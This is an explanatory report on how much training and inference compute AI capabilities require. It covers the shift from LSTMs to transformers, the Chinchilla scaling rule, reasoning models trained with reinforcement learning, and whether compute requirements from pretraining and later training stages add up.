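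The compute-equivalent gain from this second shift was therefore between two and four relative to ResNets and close to one relative to the best convolutional networks. A compute requirement estimated from ResNets would have been at most about four times too high for the vision transformer. At Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, ordinary algorithmic progress reduces compute requirements fourfold in 18 months.

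## What did the move from recurrent networks to transformers do to compute requirements?

Google researchers designed the transformer for text, where it replaced recurrent networks and seems to have saved far more compute than it later did for photographs. Estimates of the saving for text run from about sevenfold to more than a thousandfold. The range is wide partly because the saving appears to grow with the size of the training run, and partly because researchers have little evidence on how well large recurrent networks would have done.

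### How the two networks read text

A recurrent network reads one token at a time. It carries a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, from each token to the next, and anything it uses from earlier in the text has to fit in that list. The leading type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which uses learned gates to control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to add.

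A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token, and each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. Each layer turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The layer then averages the values, weighted by these scores:

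attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

During training, the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can process all its tokens at once. A mask stops each prediction from using later tokens. An LSTM can't compute its state at one token until it has computed its state at the previous one. Processing several texts in parallel uses more of the chip's capacity, but the chip's memory limits how many it can handle. The transformer loses its advantage when it generates text, because it must then also finish each token before starting the next.

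Attention also shortens the path between distant words. In an LSTM, information from the first token has to be preserved through 99 updates to reach the hundredth, while in a transformer it gets there in one step. But the computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of n tokens and a network of width w, it grows as n²w, compared with nw² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes less computation only when n is smaller than w, as it usually is when translating single sentences.

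### Training costs in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. They scored its translations using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the transformer with the leading systems of the time. An ensemble is several networks whose predictions are averaged.

| System | German BLEU | Training FLOP | French BLEU | Training FLOP |
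|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

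In German, the smaller transformer beat GNMT with a seventh of the compute. In French, it scored below GNMT, but the larger transformer beat GNMT with about a sixth of the compute. (The paper's text gives the larger model's French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, which would put it just behind the GNMT ensemble.) Because the winning transformers also translated better, the compute savings at equal quality must have been more than sixfold or sevenfold. The smaller transformer also beat the GNMT ensemble in German, which used 55 times as much compute, but averaging separate networks is an inefficient way to use compute.

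"Attention Is All You Need" calculates these FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU, so they measure chip time. If LSTMs left the chips idle more often, as their step-by-step training would suggest, part of the reduction came from using the hardware better rather than from doing less arithmetic.

### Where LSTMs fell behind

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens, as one would expect if an LSTM's fixed-length state can't hold enough of a long text.

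Comparing models with equal numbers of parameters doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, because those models can use different amounts of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers that reuse the same parameters several times did slightly better than ordinary ones for their number of parameters, but slightly worse for their compute.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a transformer's shape has very little effect on its performance. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 made little difference when the number of parameters stayed the same.

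### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain over a range of sizes by training three kinds of network on the same web text: an LSTM of the kind available before 2017, a modern transformer, and an early-style transformer without four later refinements. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind and counted FLOP directly, so their results leave out any benefit from keeping chips busier.

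They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. For each kind of network they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute C and fitted

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

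The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the four refinements helped by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so according to these fits, each tenfold increase in a modern transformer's compute multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute notable models used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. At the 2023 level, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain is about 1,300-fold even for the early-style transformer. A forecaster who had fitted only the LSTM curve would have estimated that matching the early-style transformer's loss at that level required about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

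### Dividing compute between model and data

The gain of 1,300 assumes that developers divided their compute well between a larger model and more training text, which they probably did not do at first. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most extra compute on size, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for the same increase in compute. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained with it.

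Later studies traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the models, to leaving out some of their parameters, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the old rule wastes, treating the Chinchilla scaling law as correct. Evaluating it at several budgets gives these factors:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
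|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The rules agree almost exactly near 10¹⁹ FLOP, so an experiment at that scale would have shown no benefit from switching. The historical saving is less certain than the formula implies, because for many models only the developer knows which rule it used.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total reduction in training compute as of 2023 by multiplying three factors. Moving from LSTMs to transformers, with model size and training data balanced by Kaplan's rule, cut compute 352-fold. Switching to the Chinchilla rule cut it another 3.7-fold. Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale cut it a further 2.6-fold. That last factor includes a reduction of about 2-fold, estimated from other studies, for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network.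 These rounded factors multiply to about 3,390, while the paper gives 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total.

The four refinements contribute little. Removing them one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.55×, but removing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33×. Multiplying gains from separate experiments can therefore overstate their combined effect.

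Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, based on published results for 103 transformers and 127 other models. That is still 6.5 times the total of 3,360. The discrepancy is far larger at small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold gain, even with generous allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens.

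The two teams also disagree about how much of the progress came from the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate that it contributed a factor of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), which is about 20% of the total on a log scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60 from the same work, which lies outside that interval. A likely reason is that Ho and colleagues give the transformer a single factor for all scales. If its advantage grew as developers trained larger models, their method could have counted that growth as general progress over time.

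### Progress without new algorithms

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses an imaginary history to illustrate the problem. Developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then only train larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold with scale in that time, someone who compares each new model with an LSTM will measure progress of almost 40% a year, even though nobody has improved an algorithm since 2018.

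The curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply even faster apparent progress. A gain that rises 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute will rise about 70% a year if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models. The team reports a similar rate, 63% a year measured against LSTMs, for a series of transformers whose gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that data like Ho's can in principle separate the two effects, since models released in the same year vary in size. Without better algorithms, later models would do no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. But the commenter granted that the newer models in Ho's data also tend to be trained with more compute, which makes the results very noisy. In Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress, Anson Ho writes that statistical estimates of this kind mostly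 assume there is no scale dependence. He adds that his own estimate wrongly treated all laboratories' algorithms and data as equally good at any one time, so the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

The baseline matters most to a forecaster when growth in compute slows. A rate of progress measured against LSTMs would then fall even if researchers made discoveries as often as before.

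### How reliable is the extrapolation?

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. They trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so by the 6ND rule their largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Their fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, so even the 29-fold gain appears to depend on some extrapolation. The estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by about eight orders of magnitude. Epoch AI objects in its review that the advantage might grow at a different rate at larger scales.

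Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such distances. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total of 3,360 changed to between 485 and 35,860. A less favourable way of making the same change gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million.

The LSTM curve is less well supported than the transformer curve, because other teams have found similar exponents for transformers (0.092 to 0.106 in the closest comparison) but have published little on how LSTMs scale. LSTM performance also depends heavily on settings. One of the team's LSTMs reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and 5.9 with none. On the fitted LSTM curve, lowering the loss by that much would take about eight times as much compute. The team used the better setting,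 but if they missed another improvement of similar size, accounting for it would erase the whole 7.9-fold gain.

Their LSTMs also had only one layer and grew only wider, while the transformers grew wider and deeper. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size tested, though that might not hold for much larger ones. They trained the LSTMs to learn from connections across at most 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the transformers, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. But 128 tokens is a short passage, and longer passages might have increased the transformers' advantage, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs do worst far into a text.

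Other studies disagree on whether architecture affects how quickly models improve with scale. In speech recognition, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did, but Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that changing the architecture had little effect on the scaling exponent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson and colleagues, put the gain from the move to transformers at 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, somewhat below what the curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply. Several lines of evidence therefore make a gain in the tens plausible at the scale of 2017, while the gains in the hundreds or thousands at the scale of 2023 come from a single extrapolation.

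### Better data or better models?

All of these comparisons hold the training text fixed or ignore its quality. Patel and Han (2026) varied the text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took seven published transformer recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss on different collections isn't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

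At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 training text to the 2025 text had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) to the 2025 one had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The 2019 text held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 text drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would help a model most.

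Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But changing both the recipe and the text improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain you would get by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the model.

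The result shows that a compute requirement can change a lot while the architecture stays the same. Since every recipe used a transformer, it doesn't measure the effect of the move from LSTMs. Patel and Han also warn that both figures might differ for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may help it more. Many changes to the recipe were meant to keep very large training runs stable, which has little value at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

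Better training data probably explains little of the difference between 3,360 and 22,000. As Byrnes points out, Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict standard texts, and better training data helps less with that than with answering questions.

Byrnes concludes that, apart from the transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's rule, better learning algorithms have reduced compute requirements less than tenfold since 2018. He says he has no experience training language models, but he checks his view against nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source project. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. If his guess is roughly right, large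 savings are possible without large improvements in algorithms.

Another commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A reply on the team's behalf said these came after the study period, which ends in early 2023. According to Epoch AI's review, better data and gains that grow with scale both matter, but neither clearly explains all the progress. The review notes that capabilities rose in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that grow with scale.

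### Newer recurrent networks

The LSTM in these comparisons is an old design. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out later versions, including xLSTM, a redesign with a larger memory and a state that chips can compute in parallel during training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares xLSTMs and transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and reports that xLSTM reaches a lower loss with the same compute. xLSTM also uses the same compute per token regardless of text length, while a transformer's attention needs more per token as the text grows.

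If other teams confirm this, the old networks took so much compute to train because of the limits of one kind of recurrent network, not because of recurrence itself. The transformer's large gains would then resemble the vision transformer's advantage over ResNets, which disappeared once researchers modernised the convolutional network. A compute requirement estimated from transformers would carry over to xLSTM with little change, or be slightly too high.

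Even if xLSTM succeeds, other recurrent designs might not do as well. Mamba, introduced in 2023, updates its state by a different rule that also allows parallel training, and hybrid models mix recurrent layers with attention. Each would need its own comparison with transformers at equal compute and across a wide range of model sizes. A success for xLSTM also would not reduce the compute developers saved by switching to transformers in 2017, because the LSTM was the recurrent network available then, and xLSTM's designers had years of experience with transformers to draw on.

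## Did reasoning models change how much compute a capability needs?

Reasoning models kept the transformer but changed how developers train and run it. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. It writes long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and it did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on tests of mathematics and science. Training o1 probably took only slightly more compute than training GPT-4o, but o1 uses much more compute than GPT-4o for each answer.

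### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup in which a model with 8 billion parameters writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems in each training step. Each answer can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.

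The training algorithm compares each answer's grade with the average for the same problem. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem on which all 16 answers get the same grade. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because habits that increase its chance of a right answer become more common.

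Reasoning models use compute in pretraining, reinforcement learning, and inference. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, according to the 6ND rule. Reinforcement learning takes about 8, because the model must first generate each token (2 FLOP per parameter) and then learn from it (6 more). One step of Khatri and colleagues' training would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if every answer ran to full length. That step would produce 11 million tokens but only 768 grades, whereas in pretraining the model would learn from every one of those tokens. Each full-length answer from the finished model takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of inference compute.

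Reinforcement learning at first used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining did, for example 3.75% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The amount has since grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that it rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

### A tenfold gain in pretraining compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how many times more pretraining compute than GPT-4o an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1's benchmark score. They derived this ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, from an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute, fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

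Ho and Berg also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. Across the benchmarks and models they tried, the gains were mostly between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. They think this is plausibly more than the transformer contributed. Their view fits Ho's earlier estimate of about sevenfold for the transformer, but not the much larger figures of Gundlach and colleagues.

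The gain came with much longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its "extended thinking" multiplies that by another 10 to 20, so its answers can be 20 to 60 times as long as the older model's.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. OpenAI's newer GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and may understate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed. Some models' training data may have included the test questions, and o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Very large gains are also hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for an ordinary pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

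The gain also depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection, and barely any on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, where models guess a photograph's location. Ho and Berg suspect that reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer, but they note exceptions, including a test of open-ended creative answers on which reasoning models did well. Most benchmark tasks are checkable, so the average gain on real work could be smaller.

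In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes doubts that training on checkable rewards can be quantified as an efficiency gain. Ho and Berg's method gives a meaningful number only where a larger ordinary model could plausibly have reached the same score.

### Longer answers or better training?

Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and estimate that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about 3.2.

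Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, divided the improvement differently using the same data. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below that line at its shorter answer length. He attributes this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
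|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The two analyses disagree partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers even with extended thinking turned off. Ho and Berg attribute the benefit of that extra length to training, while Ord attributes it to inference.

Ord's split also depends on whether one adds the training or the longer answers first. He measures what training adds at the old answer length, but not what the old model would have gained from writing 30 times as much. If a model without the training can't make good use of such long answers, most of the improvement can't be credited to either one alone. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that much of the benefit comes through longer answers. It adds that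 reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

Developers can also spend inference compute on a base model by letting it try a problem many times. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems at the first attempt, but the original model solved more within 1,024 attempts. In those cases, training mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%. It also raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so the trained model solved some problems that the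 original had failed in all 1,024 attempts.

### How steeply must reinforcement learning compute rise?

Ord also used charts that OpenAI published with o1 to compare the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At these rates, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute.

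That was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. The table shows how total training compute rises as reinforcement learning compute grows, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

Ord estimates that each row gives about the same improvement as making answers three times as long. He thinks xAI's Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025, which would mean the cheap increases were nearly over.

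Ord then estimates that matching the gain from a new GPT generation, which used to take 100 times more pretraining compute, would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This assumes that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference. Jones's results in Hex, which Ord cites in support, imply only about 225 times more. That figure would lower the estimate to about 50,000 times, which is still far out of reach for a developer who already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

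Epoch AI considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the charts show only a few points from which to estimate a slope. Better training methods can also change the slope, and OpenAI had little reason to optimise it while reinforcement learning used little compute. Epoch notes that Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older method, although at much smaller scale. If OpenAI doubled its slope, 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning would improve performance by the same amount as 100 times more for inference.

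### Curves that flatten

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the share of problems solved, R, depends on reinforcement learning compute, C. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

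For their method, B is about 2, so going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about four times the compute. This is much better than Ord's rate, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the gain here stops at the particular model's ceiling. The 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling was about 61% of the test problems, and more reinforcement learning by the same method would not get it past that.

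Changing the method sometimes raised the ceiling a great deal. With an earlier version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Without that change, no amount of reinforcement learning compute would reach 55%, so the change's compute-equivalent gain for that target is infinite. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. A developer who reaches the ceiling may therefore have to pretrain a larger model.

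A performance ceiling is hard to predict from early training. Cheng and colleagues found that a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) and a curve with a ceiling often fitted the first 200 steps of training almost equally well. When they continued two runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the performance of the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

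The best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changes with scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where small models can already play well enough for training differences to show. They pretrained models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a 20-million-parameter model judged on its first attempt at each puzzle, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. More pretraining was often the better use of compute when models had to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

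### Does the higher inference cost last?

Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay for inference every time someone uses it. Ord therefore expects the cost of reasoning models to be ongoing. He also says that AI companies already spend more on running models than on training them, but Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 show $2.7 billion for inference compute and $4.1 billion for research and development compute. The research and development figure includes experiments, so Ord could still be right if he means only final training runs.

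Epoch AI argues that the burden on any given task is temporary, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in cost on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

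At those rates, the price of an answer 30 times as long would fall back to the old level in a year and a half to two years. But part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and competition between companies, so the compute needed for each answer falls more slowly.

Some of the saving does come from using less compute. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and train models to reason more briefly. Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes a similar technique at Meta called "thought compression". Epoch warns that imitation makes models more brittle and that benchmarks probably overstate their abilities. There may also be a size below which no model can handle complicated work.

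The most advanced tasks remain expensive because costs fall only for what models can already do. Epoch gives the example of a programming job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. At the fastest rate of decline, the job would cost $500 two years later, but by then users would probably want something harder.

### Why training compute stopped ranking models

Until 2025, each new GPT model took more training compute than the one before. GPT-5, released that August, probably took less than GPT-4.5, released in February, yet it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the returns to reinforcement learning. As a rough illustration, it compares a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further with a reasoning model that performs as well after $20 million of pretraining and the same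 $2 million of further training. The total cost falls about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolated from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which differ mainly in size, and found that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as its pretraining compute would predict. Scaling up pretraining still worked, but reinforcement learning offered more improvement per dollar.

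OpenAI also lacked the chips for a much larger model. In Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run, 100 times larger than GPT-4's by the article's estimate, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. Josh You did not expect a new run of that size until 2027.

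The comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's annual spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch's estimates date from a year earlier, so they can't be used to check that prediction.

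Reasoning models also complicate estimates of algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought this too high, partly because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. When a model reaches a score with less training compute but longer answers, the estimate includes the full reduction in training compute but not the extra inference compute.

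Pretraining has become more efficient too. Meta reports that its Muse Spark model can match the older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute, and credits the savings to changes in pretraining. Meta based this claim on a scaling law fitted to small models, and no outside group has the data to check it. If the claim is right, some of the recent fall in training requirements would have happened without reasoning models.

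### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also finds that METR's task length began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch connects both changes with reasoning models, although the first came five months before o1.

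METR's own figures suggest a larger change. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but that is at most about a third of one doubling, too little to explain the acceleration. The best models had reached 16 hours by May 2026, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer lengths, so the trend since then is uncertain.

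These measures don't hold inference compute fixed, so part of the acceleration may reflect developers using more of it on each task. Other causes have also become important. According to Globaia's secondhand account of a METR study at Anthropic, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of that later speed-up to AI helping with the research, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

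### When do longer answers cancel the saving?

Suppose an ordinary model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining to reach some capability and writes 500-token answers, while a reasoning model needs 10²⁵ FLOP plus another 20% for reinforcement learning. If both use 20 training tokens per parameter, the reasoning model has about a third as many parameters, so each token it writes takes about a third as much compute.

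| Length of the reasoning model's answers | Inference compute per answer | Answers before total compute is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times as long | 9.5 times as much | 11 billion |
| 10 times as long | 3.2 times as much | 45 billion |
| 3 times as long | slightly less | never |

A laboratory solving a few thousand research problems would save nearly 90% of the compute, but a service giving a billion long answers a day would use up that saving in 11 days. The service could, however, reserve long reasoning for the questions that need it.

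For checkable tasks such as mathematics, the training requirement fell by roughly a factor of ten and some of the compute moved to inference. Total compute fell for light use and rose for heavy use, and it has been falling again for established tasks as developers shorten the answers. For writing and other tasks that are hard to check, the evidence shows much less change. A forecaster who counted only training compute would have overestimated the requirement for mathematics about tenfold, which would have made the forecast one to two and a half years too late at the growth rates used earlier for Cotra's and Davidson's models.

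## When a new method builds on a pretrained model, do compute requirements add up or start again?

Reasoning models start from a pretrained base model, so a forecaster who had already estimated how much pretraining an ability needs must decide how useful that estimate still is.

### Addition, multiplication or replacement

The gains from the two stages might add. Each stage would improve the model by an amount that depends only on its own compute, so the same reinforcement learning run would help a weak base model as much as a strong one. A forecaster would keep the old estimate of the compute needed for pretraining's share of the improvement and add the compute the new stage needs to provide the rest.

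Reinforcement learning might instead multiply the value of pretraining. The same reinforcement learning run would help a strong base model more than a weak one, and wouldn't help an untrained model at all. A forecaster would divide the old compute estimate by that multiplier, then add the compute for the reinforcement learning stage, which could be small.

The new stage might instead replace the old one. If a model could learn the ability through reinforcement learning alone, the forecaster couldn't use the pretraining estimate to work out how much compute that takes, and would have to start again.

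### Why reinforcement learning began from base models

Reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a problem has one correct answer, 50 tokens long. An untrained model picks tokens at random, so its chance of success is 50,000^(−50), or about 10⁻²³⁵. It would need about 10²³⁵ attempts on average to succeed once. GPT-4's training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be infeasible even if each attempt took a single FLOP.

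Real problems usually allow more than one wording of the answer, but even if any of ten tokens were acceptable at each step, the model would still need about 10¹⁸⁵ attempts.

A base model that succeeds 1% of the time needs only about 100 attempts, on average, to succeed once. If the answer is 50 tokens long, the model is choosing an acceptable token about 91% of the time. The table shows how the number of attempts depends on this per-token rate, assuming every token is equally hard and one mistake ruins the answer.

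| Chance of an acceptable token | Chance of a correct answer | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 10⁻²³⁵ | 10²³⁵ |
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |

Raising the base model's per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% cuts the number of attempts needed about 360-fold. This suggests that compute requirements don't simply add up, because the value of each attempt depends heavily on pretraining.

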